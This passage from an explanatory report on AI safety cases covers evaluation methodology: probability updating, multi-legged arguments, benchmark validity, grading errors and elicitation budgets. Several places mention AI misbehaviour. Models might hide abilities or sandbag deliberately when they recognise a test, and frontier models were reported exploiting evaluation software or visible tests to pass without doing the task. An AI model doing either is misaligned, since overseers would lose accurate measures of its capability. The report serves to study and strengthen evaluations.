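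The starting figure depends on the outside evidence. It might be 0.20 if four of twenty comparable models had the capability, and 0.50 if a later study found the capability in half of them. Evidence that the task needs far more computing power than the developer used might lower the figure to 0.05.

| Probability of danger before testing | After one low score | After a second, independent low score | After a second low score with the same cause |
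|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Outside evidence that lowers the starting probability from 0.20 to 0.05 reduces the remaining doubt slightly more than a second, fully independent test does. Outside evidence can also weaken the developer's case by raising the starting probability. If it is 0.50, two independent low scores leave more doubt than a single low score would at 0.20.

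The example states whether the tests are independent, but in practice the results don't show how dependent they are, because two low scores look the same whether or not they have a common cause. A developer can only argue for independence by explaining how each piece of evidence might be wrong and why the others would not be wrong in the same way.

### Multi-legged arguments

Safety engineers call this kind of argument multi-legged. Each leg is a separate line of reasoning towards the same claim, with its own evidence and assumptions. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes several versions. A British defence standard suggested one leg based on logical proof and another on statistical testing. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs to argue that the software in its protection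 system would work when needed. In other cases the legs use the same evidence and differ only in that separate teams analyse it without communicating.

Bloomfield and Littlewood also calculated how much a second leg adds to confidence in a claim. Suppose a leg is based on testing, and there is a 10% chance that its assumptions are wrong, for example because the test conditions don't represent real use. In that case the leg gives no support. Suppose also that, even if the assumptions hold, the results leave a 10% chance that the claim is false. Confidence in the claim is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. More testing of the same kind can reduce the doubt about the results but not the doubt about the assumptions, so it can't raise confidence above 90%.

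Now add a second testing leg with the same figures. Confidence depends on how likely it is that both sets of assumptions are wrong together:

- If the chance is 1%, confidence rises to 89.1%.
- If it is 5%, confidence rises only to 85.5%.
- If it is 10%, so that the two sets always fail together, confidence stays at 81%.

These figures are conservative, because the calculation treats two sound legs as no better than one. Confidence rises further when the second leg is a different kind of evidence. If it is a mathematical proof whose assumptions have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, confidence reaches 98.1%, which testing alone could not achieve. Frontier safety cases have no evidence as strong as a proof, so the example shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

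Littlewood and Strigini were less hopeful about what combining evidence can do. They considered a program that had run for a long time without failing and came from a company with a good record. Together, these facts would make an assessor only slightly more confident than either would alone, because the company's record would be short. Two modest pieces of evidence combined still fall far short of supporting a claim of extreme reliability.

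### When a further leg lowers confidence

Adding a second piece of favourable evidence can even lower confidence in a safety claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a simplified probability model of a two-legged argument that a safety system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands. In the testing leg, an "oracle", a method of judging whether each run was correct, finds no failures. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the program matches its specification. Either the oracle or the specification may be wrong, and an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

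With one set of assumed beliefs, the combination worked as intended. Each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and together they left 0.045. With a different set, the result was surprising:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful verification only | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

Each leg raised confidence when it stood alone. Yet adding the successful verification to the successful tests lowered it from 0.9996 to 0.9671.

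In this example, every program passes verification against an incorrect specification, but few pass against a correct one, because a program almost never does so unless it is flawless, and few programs are. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. Errors in the specification and the oracle tend to occur together, so a pass also makes the oracle more suspect, and the thousands of clean tests become weaker evidence.

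Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in this example seem unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems. The example still refutes the general rule that more supporting evidence always helps.

The worked example with the low scores contains a small version of the same effect. Suppose that whatever hid a dangerous capability in the first test is certain to hide it in the second, while a safe model still has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. A second low score is then slightly more likely from a dangerous model than from a safe one, so it raises the probability of danger from 0.073 to 0.077.

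Evaluators should be wary of frontier model results that look too good. If a new model scores near zero on tasks that smaller, older models complete, something has probably gone wrong with the test. Evaluators can notice this only if they know how other models perform, which is another reason for a safety case to include evidence from outside the test.

### Assumptions that evaluators should declare

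Readers of a safety case need to know the assumptions that each kind of evidence depends on. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that regulators should make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They identify three assumptions about existing models, and judge each one separately for misuse by people and for harm by a model acting autonomously.

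| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | Perhaps justifiable with help from experts, but difficult for attackers with a state's resources | Much harder to justify, because the model may notice routes that humans miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task | Potentially justifiable if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how to justify, because the model may succeed by a route that does not need the proxy skill |
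| Evaluators have brought out enough of the model's capability | Perhaps justifiable if evaluators have better access than attackers | Unclear how to justify, because evaluators would have to come close to the model's true limit |

Developers also use evaluations to decide whether it is safe to train the next model. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones and give warning of them. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions behind this practice. Three extend the assumptions in the table to future threats and precursor skills. The others are that the dangerous capability cannot arise without the precursor, that the gap between the two is large enough for evaluators to react, that evaluators track all the inputs that make models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Of these four, they consider only tracking the inputs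 feasible at present, provided that developers report honestly. Nobody has yet made enough successful forecasts to justify trusting new ones.

Several of these assumptions can be supported only with model-independent evidence. Running a model on a task cannot show that the list of threats is complete or that the task is a necessary step towards harm. The assumption about elicitation needs both kinds of evidence. Evaluators have to report what they tried on the model, and someone has to estimate what attackers could try.

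Barnett and Thiergart want third-party experts to review the justifications, and they want developers to publish them unless that would help attackers. If the justifications are inadequate, regulators could require the developer to stop. This proposal is drastic because, by their own assessment, nobody can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous models. A strict regulator would therefore have to halt development of any model for which autonomous harm was a serious concern. They accept that consequence, but a government that does not could still adopt the duty to declare, since reviewers could learn where a safety case is weak even from an admission that an assumption lacks support.

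### What evaluations cannot show

Barnett and Thiergart argue in their companion paper that when a model completes a task, evaluators know it has at least that much capability. In principle, evaluators can also assess misuse of an existing model if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They may have that advantage if they can fine-tune the model and attackers can't. They lose it if someone steals or publishes the weights, so a claim based on testing can depend on the company's computer security.

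They then describe four things that evaluations cannot do as long as evaluators measure capability by observing behaviour:

- *Set an upper limit on capability.* Better tools or further training may bring success at a task the model previously failed. A model that narrowly fails every component of a task may also learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.
- *Reliably forecast the next model's capabilities.* The precursor and the dangerous capability may arise together, for instance if a single underlying improvement produces both, or the gap between them may fall between two scheduled evaluations.
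- *Robustly assess autonomous models.* A misaligned model might use abilities that evaluators failed to find, or hide them. Evaluators also lack a way to measure the tendencies that would govern how it uses those abilities.
- *Cover unknown risks.* A language model that has also learned from genetic data, for example, might find biological threats that nobody has thought to test for.

The claim about upper limits is logically correct, but an evaluation can be useful without setting a strict limit. In the worked example, one low score cut the probability of danger from 0.20 to 0.07, even though the test missed almost a third of dangerous models. Barnett and Thiergart say only that a failure to find a capability is not strong evidence *on its own*, so it could still count as part of a larger case. They also accept that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people could get the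 model to do.

Their conclusion about autonomous models is harder to qualify. If a model might hide its abilities, every test of it could fail for the same reason, and outside evidence can only partly compensate. Records of past attacks and expert baselines cover human attackers and human skills, so they provide little evidence of what an AI system would do by itself.

### Objections to outside evidence

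The most basic problem with adding outside evidence to a safety case is that so much of it rests on judgement. Someone has to decide which models are comparable, which experts to ask and how much weight to give them. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that expert judgement will probably always play an important part, because much of the uncertainty about a safety claim comes from a lack of knowledge. Test results involve judgement too, because someone chose the tasks, the threshold and the amount of elicitation.

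Although judgement is unavoidable, it can still be bad. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a study which found that, for more than a century, physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their estimates of physical constants, such as the speed of light, even though rival laboratories were checking one another's work. Experts on AI misuse have much less data, and the forecasting surveys of biological risk have already shown them wrong in both directions.

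The best response is to show how much the result depends on the judgement. In the worked example, starting probabilities between 0.05 and 0.50 lead to final probabilities between 0.016 and 0.24 after one low score. If a developer would release the model at 0.016 but withhold it at 0.24, the safety case should make clear that the test has not settled the question. A regulator can also limit how low a failure probability a developer may claim, however much evidence there is. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never allowed an assumed failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Plants that needed a lower probability had to add separate protection. Bloomfield and Rushby have since proposed a way to calculate confidence in a whole assurance argument, although someone still has to supply the judgements it uses.

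Outside evidence cannot replace testing, because it does not distinguish between models. The number of trained virologists, for example, is the same whether a model is harmless or dangerous. Outside evidence sets the level of concern at which the assessment begins, and test results then raise or lower that level for a particular model.

The objection has more force when a developer argues that its next model will be safe because its earlier ones were. Littlewood and Strigini analysed this kind of reasoning for software. If all *n* earlier products of a method succeeded, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Nine safe models in a row would therefore give a probability of about 91% that the tenth is safe. That figure is generous, because the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones,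 and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. The assumption is especially hard to justify for a frontier model, because its developer built it to do things that its predecessors could not.

A developer may still select only the outside evidence that favors release. It could cite whichever panel gave the lowest estimate of risk, or count only the earlier models that turned out to be harmless. Independent review, which Buhl and colleagues already include in the process for safety cases, offers some protection, but a reviewer may not know what the developer left out.

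An advantage of model-independent evidence over test scores is that a developer can choose it before the model exists. The developer can name its expert panels, comparison models and starting probabilities in advance, and use the same ones for every release in a given period. A regulator could also publish a common set for all developers, so that two companies with similar models could not start from very different estimates of the risk. In either case, evidence chosen a year ahead may be out of date by the time of release. The developer or regulator would also need to decide beforehand what new findings would justify a change, and apply that rule equally whether the findings raise or lower the estimated risk.

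## Whether a test measures the capability it names

The worked examples in the last section assumed that a test had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Evaluators seldom know these rates for a real test. Errors come from wrong answer keys, leaked questions, unreliable graders, and tests that measure something other than the capability they name.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as openness to experience. Evaluators can't directly observe a model's skill in virology either, so they have to infer it from the model's answers.

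Internal validity is the degree to which a result is accurate within the test setting. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological faults that could undermine them. Developers can show this by, for example, using enough questions, keeping them out of the training data, controlling for confounding variables, reading the model's outputs closely and reporting how much human graders agree. The Code also requires external validity and reproducibility. Its glossary does not define construct validity, although its definition of external validity partly covers the concept.

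A test can have internal validity without construct validity. Suppose evaluators check every answer key for the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, confirm that the model has not seen the questions, and get the same score with several phrasings. The score then has internal validity because it accurately shows how many of the questions the model can answer. But it has low construct validity as a measure of whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work, which the questions barely test. A model may know every textbook answer and still be unable to work out why a cell culture died, so a high score may make the model look more dangerous than it is.

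Now suppose the evaluators claim only that the model has hazardous knowledge. The questions are a sensible way to measure that, but the score will still be wrong if the model saw many of them in training or the scoring software misreads some of its answers.

The questions are the same in both cases, and only the claim has changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, therefore treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. They adapt a procedure from educational testing:

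1. State the conclusion that the score is meant to support.
2. List the conditions under which the conclusion would follow.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence, and go through the steps again.

A developer who followed these steps with the biology questions might report that the model answers most questions about published hazardous knowledge, and that the test provides no evidence about laboratory troubleshooting. This claim is weaker than "low biological risk", but readers can check it.

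Even using a score to predict the model's performance on more questions of the same kind requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka name three that are together sufficient: the questions are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from a single population, and there are enough of them.

### How benchmark designers handle validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the designers of language model benchmarks had dealt with construct validity. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. The researchers then used GPT-4o mini to exclude articles outside their scope, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed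 an old one.

The reviewers recorded what each article's benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers concluded. Most articles (78.2%) defined the capability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity.

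Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, a reader can't easily tell whether a gap between two models is due to chance. In a relative assessment, chance alone could make a new model look more or less dangerous than the reference model.

The review also found faults in sampling, the way designers choose a test's questions from all the possible ones. It found that 12.3% of tests relied entirely on convenience sampling, or taking whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues also report a figure of 27.0%, but describe it inconsistently, in one place as the additional share that used convenience sampling in part and in another as the share that used it at all. Only 17.1% of tests drew any of their questions at random.

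Convenience sampling can bias a score in either direction. AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A biology test built from university exams would cover what examiners think is worth teaching. If attackers mostly need other knowledge, a model that knows the textbook material could look more dangerous than it is, and a model that knows more about topics the exam leaves out could look less dangerous than it is.

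Experts can look for such gaps by listing the parts of a capability and checking how many questions cover each one. Psychologists call this content validity. In the review, 61.2% of the benchmarks treated their subject as a composite of several abilities, and Bean and colleagues recommend scoring these separately. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about planning an experiment but 20% of those about fixing a failed one. Its overall score is 83% if nine-tenths of the questions are about planning, and 55% if half are. Neither average shows that the model is weak at fixing failed experiments, which the whole project may depend on.

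The review has its own measurement problems. A second reviewer independently coded only 46 of the articles. The researchers measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which compares *A*, the share of cases in which two reviewers agree, with the agreement expected if they chose at random among *q* options:

κ = (*A* − 1/*q*) / (1 − 1/*q*)

The reviewers' average kappa was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they agreed 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest.

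The automated screening may also have excluded some relevant articles, although it performed reasonably well on a sample of 50. More importantly for dangerous capabilities, the review omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review or that researchers publish in specialised venues. These include many biology and cyber tests, so the 16% figure is not an estimate for them.

### Correlation with other tests

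If two tests measure the same capability, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). A test should also correlate less strongly with tests of different capabilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a virology test correlate as closely with scores on a history quiz as with scores on another virology test, the first test provides no evidence about virology in particular.

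Developers sometimes want tests that lack discriminant validity. For relative assessments, the Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broad capabilities such as mathematical reasoning, so that a developer can judge a model's ability in high-risk fields without testing each one exhaustively. This works as long as models improve in every field together. A new model trained heavily on virology might match an older model on general tests but far exceed it in virology, and the comparison would make the new model look safer than it is. The Forum acknowledges this and suggests that subject experts look out for such narrow gains.

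With many tests, researchers can examine all the correlations at once using a latent factor model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, writes the basic version as

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one AI model's scores on all the tests, and *f* is its level on a smaller number of underlying capabilities, called factors. The matrix *L* contains the loadings, which show how strongly each test depends on each factor. The error term *e* covers whatever is specific to a single test, such as confusing wording. If two tests measure virology and a third does not, the first two should load clearly on the same factor, and the third less so. Researchers estimate the factors from the scores alone and then have to decide what each one represents.

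Larger language models do better at almost everything, so a factor that looks like a capability may just reflect size, a problem that does not arise with human test-takers. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found one factor, which they named "Artificial General Ability", that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results. Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size. Principal component analysis, a rival method in computer science, also tends to pick up size. Because it has no error term, the quirks of a particular test can also look like capability.

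The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", which treats size as one cause of capability. For an AI model with *n* parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the levels of capability are

*f* = *w* log *n* + *ε*

where *w* is the effect of size on each capability and *ε* is everything that size does not explain. The scores then depend on *f* as before. Kearns also transforms each score *B*, because accuracy on a multiple-choice test starts at the guessing rate *c* and levels off towards 100%. Apart from constants, the transformed score is log[(*B* − *c*) / (1 − *B*)].

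The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of open models' test results. They covered 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that includes detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. The average correlation between scores on different parts was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size.

Kearns compared four versions of the analysis, with or without size and with raw or transformed scores. The simplest version, with raw scores and no size, produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the tests' shared variance. In the full version, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%, and roughly matched simple counting and parsing, commonsense reasoning, and keeping track of several steps. Including size gave better results on measures that balance fit against simplicity, but slightly worse results on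 measures of fit alone.

Kearns concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is an illusion. However, the version with transformed scores but without size split the variance almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%). Most of the change therefore seems to come from the transformation, and the evidence that the general factor was merely size is weaker than the thesis suggests.

Kearns then hid each part of the benchmark in turn and tried to predict the scores of the top 20% of models on it from those of the other 80%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the method based on principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 parts, but chance could easily have produced the difference in average error (*p* = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from the part on sequences of events in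 time.

The thesis included no tests of dangerous capabilities, and all its questions were multiple-choice puzzles unlike real work. A developer with only a few models and its own private tests could not easily repeat the analysis. When Burnell and colleagues fitted a factor model to only 29 language models, the fit was poor, as they had expected with so small a sample. The thesis still identifies a possible fault in a biology test. If the test mainly measures general ability, it will overstate the danger of a large model with little skill in biology and understate the danger of a small specialised model.

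### Broken questions

To find wrong answers in the key, someone has to solve the questions again and investigate any disagreement. Correlations cannot show whether the key is wrong on a particular question.

In February 2026, OpenAI published such an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench. In this benchmark, models have to fix real faults in software projects, and the Frontier Model Forum lists it among the tests that developers use to assess autonomous capabilities. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the set, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set.

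OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. An audit of failures is also likely to miss test cases that accept wrong solutions, because models pass those problems.

Tests written by experts can contain such errors too. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI issued a corrected edition, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It published the corrected set of the hardest problems as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

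The effect of broken questions on a score is easy to calculate. If a share *b* of the questions always marks correct answers as wrong, and the model would score *p* on a sound test, then its actual score is

(1 − *b*) × *p*

No model can score above 1 − *b*, and the loss, *b* × *p*, is largest for the most capable models. If the 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified rejected every correct solution and the other problems were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model that correctly solved 80% of the problems would score 67%. The real limit is less strict because a flawed test case may reject some correct solutions and accept others. A model that has memorised the original fix from its training data can pass such a test, while a model that writes an equally good fix of its own fails. A score above the calculated limit may therefore indicate memorisation.

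Wrong keys in a multiple-choice test penalise knowledge in particular. Suppose each question has four options, and a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

(1 − *b*) × *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

| Share of questions with a wrong key | Highest possible score from knowledge | Score of a model that knows 80% of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 85% |
| 5% | 95% | 81% |
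| 10% | 90% | 77% |
| 20% | 80% | 69% |

A model that guesses at random still scores 25% in every row. If a developer sets its threshold at 80%, wrong answer keys for a tenth of the questions are enough to make the knowledgeable model look safe. The wrong keys matter less if the threshold comes from human experts who took the same test, because their scores will have been lowered too.

Other faulty questions raise the score. If the wording gives the answer away, the model looks more dangerous than it is.

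### Contamination

A test is contaminated when the model has seen its questions or answers in training. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems. Bean and colleagues say contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They point to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, where models scored significantly lower on new questions of the same kind written by researchers. Developers can also tune their methods to a popular benchmark without training on its questions, with a similar effect.

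If a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the questions and would score *p* on the others, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*. With 30% memorised, a model that would otherwise score 40% scores 58%, so it appears more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is.

In a relative assessment, contamination can have the opposite effect. Suppose this model is the safe reference, and a developer compares it with a new model that was not trained on any of the questions and scores 55%. The new model is considerably more capable, but it looks weaker. A developer that checks only its new model for contamination would miss this error.

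Test designers can keep some questions secret, generate new ones automatically, or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test and remove it from their training data. Writing a new test offers only limited protection against saturation, to which contamination can contribute. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old.

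### Errors in grading

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match, which checks whether an answer is identical to the key. This method is easy to apply and consistent, but it marks a correct answer in an unexpected format as wrong, which makes the model look less dangerous. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can follow the format.

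Free-text answers, such as advice on a failed experiment, need a human grader or another language model. The review found that 17.1% of benchmarks used a model as a grader. Such a grader can make two kinds of mistake. If it rejects a share *r* of good answers and accepts a share *a* of bad ones, the score becomes

*p* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Suppose the grader rejects 10% of good answers and accepts 5% of bad ones. A model with a true success rate of 2% then scores 6.7%, while one with a true rate of 90% scores 81.5%. The grader's errors make the weak model look more dangerous than it is and the strong model less dangerous. With these error rates, the errors cancel out when the true rate is one third.

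Experts can estimate how often the automated grader accepts bad answers (*a*) and rejects good ones (*r*) by grading a sample of the answers themselves, preferably without seeing the automated grades. The corrected success rate is then (score − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*). For weak models, this correction is easily thrown off by a small error in *a*. If *a* is estimated at 5% but is really 6.7%, a model with no ability would score 6.7%, and its corrected success rate would still be above zero.

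Models can also exploit the grader. Ulurmak and Kurban mention a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which frontier models used the evaluation software or visible test cases to pass without doing the task. Such passes overstate a model's skill at the task, although they may reveal a different worrying ability. Evaluators usually have to read the record of the model's actions to notice the exploit.

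### Biology and cyber tests

The error rates from the audits of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath may not apply to tests of biological or cyber capability, because those audits covered software and mathematics. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers often do too little to assess the validity of the benchmarks they use.

Scoring is probably more reliable in capture-the-flag challenges than in most tests, because software only has to check for the right string. Faults are more likely in the challenge itself. A misconfigured server may make the flag impossible to reach, in which case every model will look less dangerous. If the designers forgot to hide the file containing the flag, a model can find it without any hacking skill and will look more dangerous. The Forum also notes that these challenges capture only limited aspects of real cyber threats. Auditing individual challenges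 would not fix this problem of construct validity.

In biology, software usually cannot check whether a suggested laboratory step would work, so the answer key depends on expert judgement. Experts may disagree, or a model may suggest a newer method than the question's author knew. In both cases the model can lose marks for a defensible answer and look less dangerous.

Publishing the questions would let outsiders find these faults, but it would also contaminate the test and might help attackers. Confidential audits are one way to find the faults without publishing the questions. The Code requires developers, with some exceptions, to use independent external evaluators and give them the information they need, which can include test sets and past results. It also calls for a budget large enough to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score.

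An auditor with little time should probably begin with the questions that capable models fail, because an argument that a model lacks a capability depends on low scores. The audit also needs a random sample of the remaining questions to estimate how many questions in the whole test are broken and to find the ones that models pass too easily.

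## When a low score does not mean a low capability

A capable model can score low even on a test with sound questions and reliable grading. A failure shows only that the model did not complete the task with the prompt, tools and computing budget it had, so a score is a lower bound on what it can do. An inability argument requires an upper bound, because its conclusion is that no attacker could get the model to do the harmful task.

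A model's success rate depends on conditions such as the prompt, the tools, the budget and the version of the model. The inability argument concerns the highest success rate under any conditions that attackers could create, but evaluators see only the highest rate under the conditions they tried. They can use that rate in the argument only if their best attempt was at least as good as an attacker's would be. A safety case therefore has to show that the evaluators did enough elicitation.

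### Causes of a falsely low score

- *Weak prompts or tools.* The model misunderstands the task, or lacks a program that any attacker would install.
- *Too little computing time.* The test ends while the model is still making progress.
- *Refusals.* The model declines a task that it could do.
- *Software faults.* A tool crashes, or the company hosting the model runs a degraded copy, for example one that can take in less text.
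- *Sandbagging.* The model underperforms on purpose.
- *Evaluation awareness.* The model recognises the test as a test. Recognition alone does not lower a score, but it may lead the model to sandbag.

Refusals and crashes usually show up in the record of a run, but sandbagging may not, because a deliberately wrong answer can look like an ordinary mistake.

Some safeguards are also hard to spot because they weaken an answer without refusing. Users in *System Card*, a Hacker News discussion of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted Anthropic's description of one such system. For an estimated 0.03% of traffic, safeguards limit Fable 5's effectiveness by methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the model itself. An evaluator whose requests triggered these safeguards could mistake the resulting poor work for a lack of capability.

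Developers can distinguish refusal from inability by testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing. Anthropic did this when testing whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which doesn't show whether it could do the task. The helpful-only version fell well below the capability needed to run an operation on its own, and this result can support an argument that the model lacks that capability.

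### How much elicitation is enough

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires "at least" state-of-the-art elicitation to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and deception by the model. Its examples of what evaluators can adjust include computing time, rate limits, tools, the harness, prompts and fine-tuning. At a minimum, evaluators must match both the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario and the model's expected use, including the tools that the developer plans to give it and those that similar models already have.

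To match the misuse actors, evaluators need to estimate what attackers can do. The Code describes one kind of attacker, about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, though it does so in its rules on protecting model weights from theft. An attempt at a hard cyber task currently costs about $10 on average, so that budget would pay for roughly 100,000 attempts, whereas a typical evaluation makes a few hundred.

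Under the Code, developers should also give evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). For most risks, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for the evaluation.

For the procedure itself, evaluators can turn to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance published in July 2026 by a group whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, the UK and the US. Its main steps are these:

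1. Decide what the test should measure, and whether the aim is to find the model's typical performance or its best.
2. Divide the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.
3. Read the model's answers on the exploratory tasks, and compare its results with published scores to check for a degraded copy.
4. Adjust the prompts, the reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before it answers) and other settings on the tuning set. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
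5. Run the evaluation set only after tuning is complete, and document the settings, including whether safeguards were on.
6. Read transcripts throughout, especially those of failed runs, and repeat any part that a fault has spoiled.

Keeping the sets separate prevents evaluators from tuning a prompt to the tasks they then report results on. The International Network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But the mistake inflates the score, which is less dangerous than understating it when the argument is that a model lacks a capability. Separation also shrinks the evaluation set. With 71 tasks, the set would contain only 14 to 21, so a single task would change the score by five to seven percentage points. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the model stays below a threshold could reasonably tune on every task and treat the inflated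 score as a cautious estimate.

The guidance covers automated question-and-answer tests. Many of its practices also suit agent tasks, but it wasn't written for them, so it gives little help with designing a harness or setting a budget for a long cyberattack task.

### What more computing time reveals

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much a larger budget raises scores on cyber tasks. They analysed ten models' attempts at 71 capture-the-flag challenges. Each model tried each challenge five times, using up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. Models received feedback on whether they had succeeded, so they could keep trying after a wrong answer.

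All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit, so even a budget of 50 million tokens was too small to show how well they could do. However, a model counted as "still improving" if its gain was equivalent to just one percentage point for a tenfold increase in budget, which is a lenient criterion.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a report on earlier work with the security company Irregular, gives a better idea of how much a larger token budget raises success rates. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models found a solution only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, a small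 sum for a frontier developer.

The effect is larger when measured by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI has put the longest task in this suite at 12 hours. The direction of the effect is more certain, because tasks that take people longer also use more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

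Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. In a relative assessment, a new model may therefore score no higher than its safe reference model with a small budget, but be far more capable with a large budget.

Many evaluations still use tight limits. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of attacks in realistic networks, allows 150 steps for breaking into a website, 500 for moving through the network afterwards, and two hours for each task. It runs some models in their developers' own harnesses, which is good elicitation. But it runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, another company's harness, so their scores may partly reflect a poor fit between model and harness.

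Larger token budgets don't help on every test. McFadyen and colleagues found that an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised FrontierMath scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although they used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, an increase from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can when it runs an exploit. A model can't check its advice on laboratory work this way, so larger budgets may also add little on biology tests, which the study did not include.

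HealthBench scores rose by 14.2 points when models could submit several answers and the researchers counted each model's best answer. Models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A novice who could not recognise the best answer would not get the full benefit of this increase.

### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

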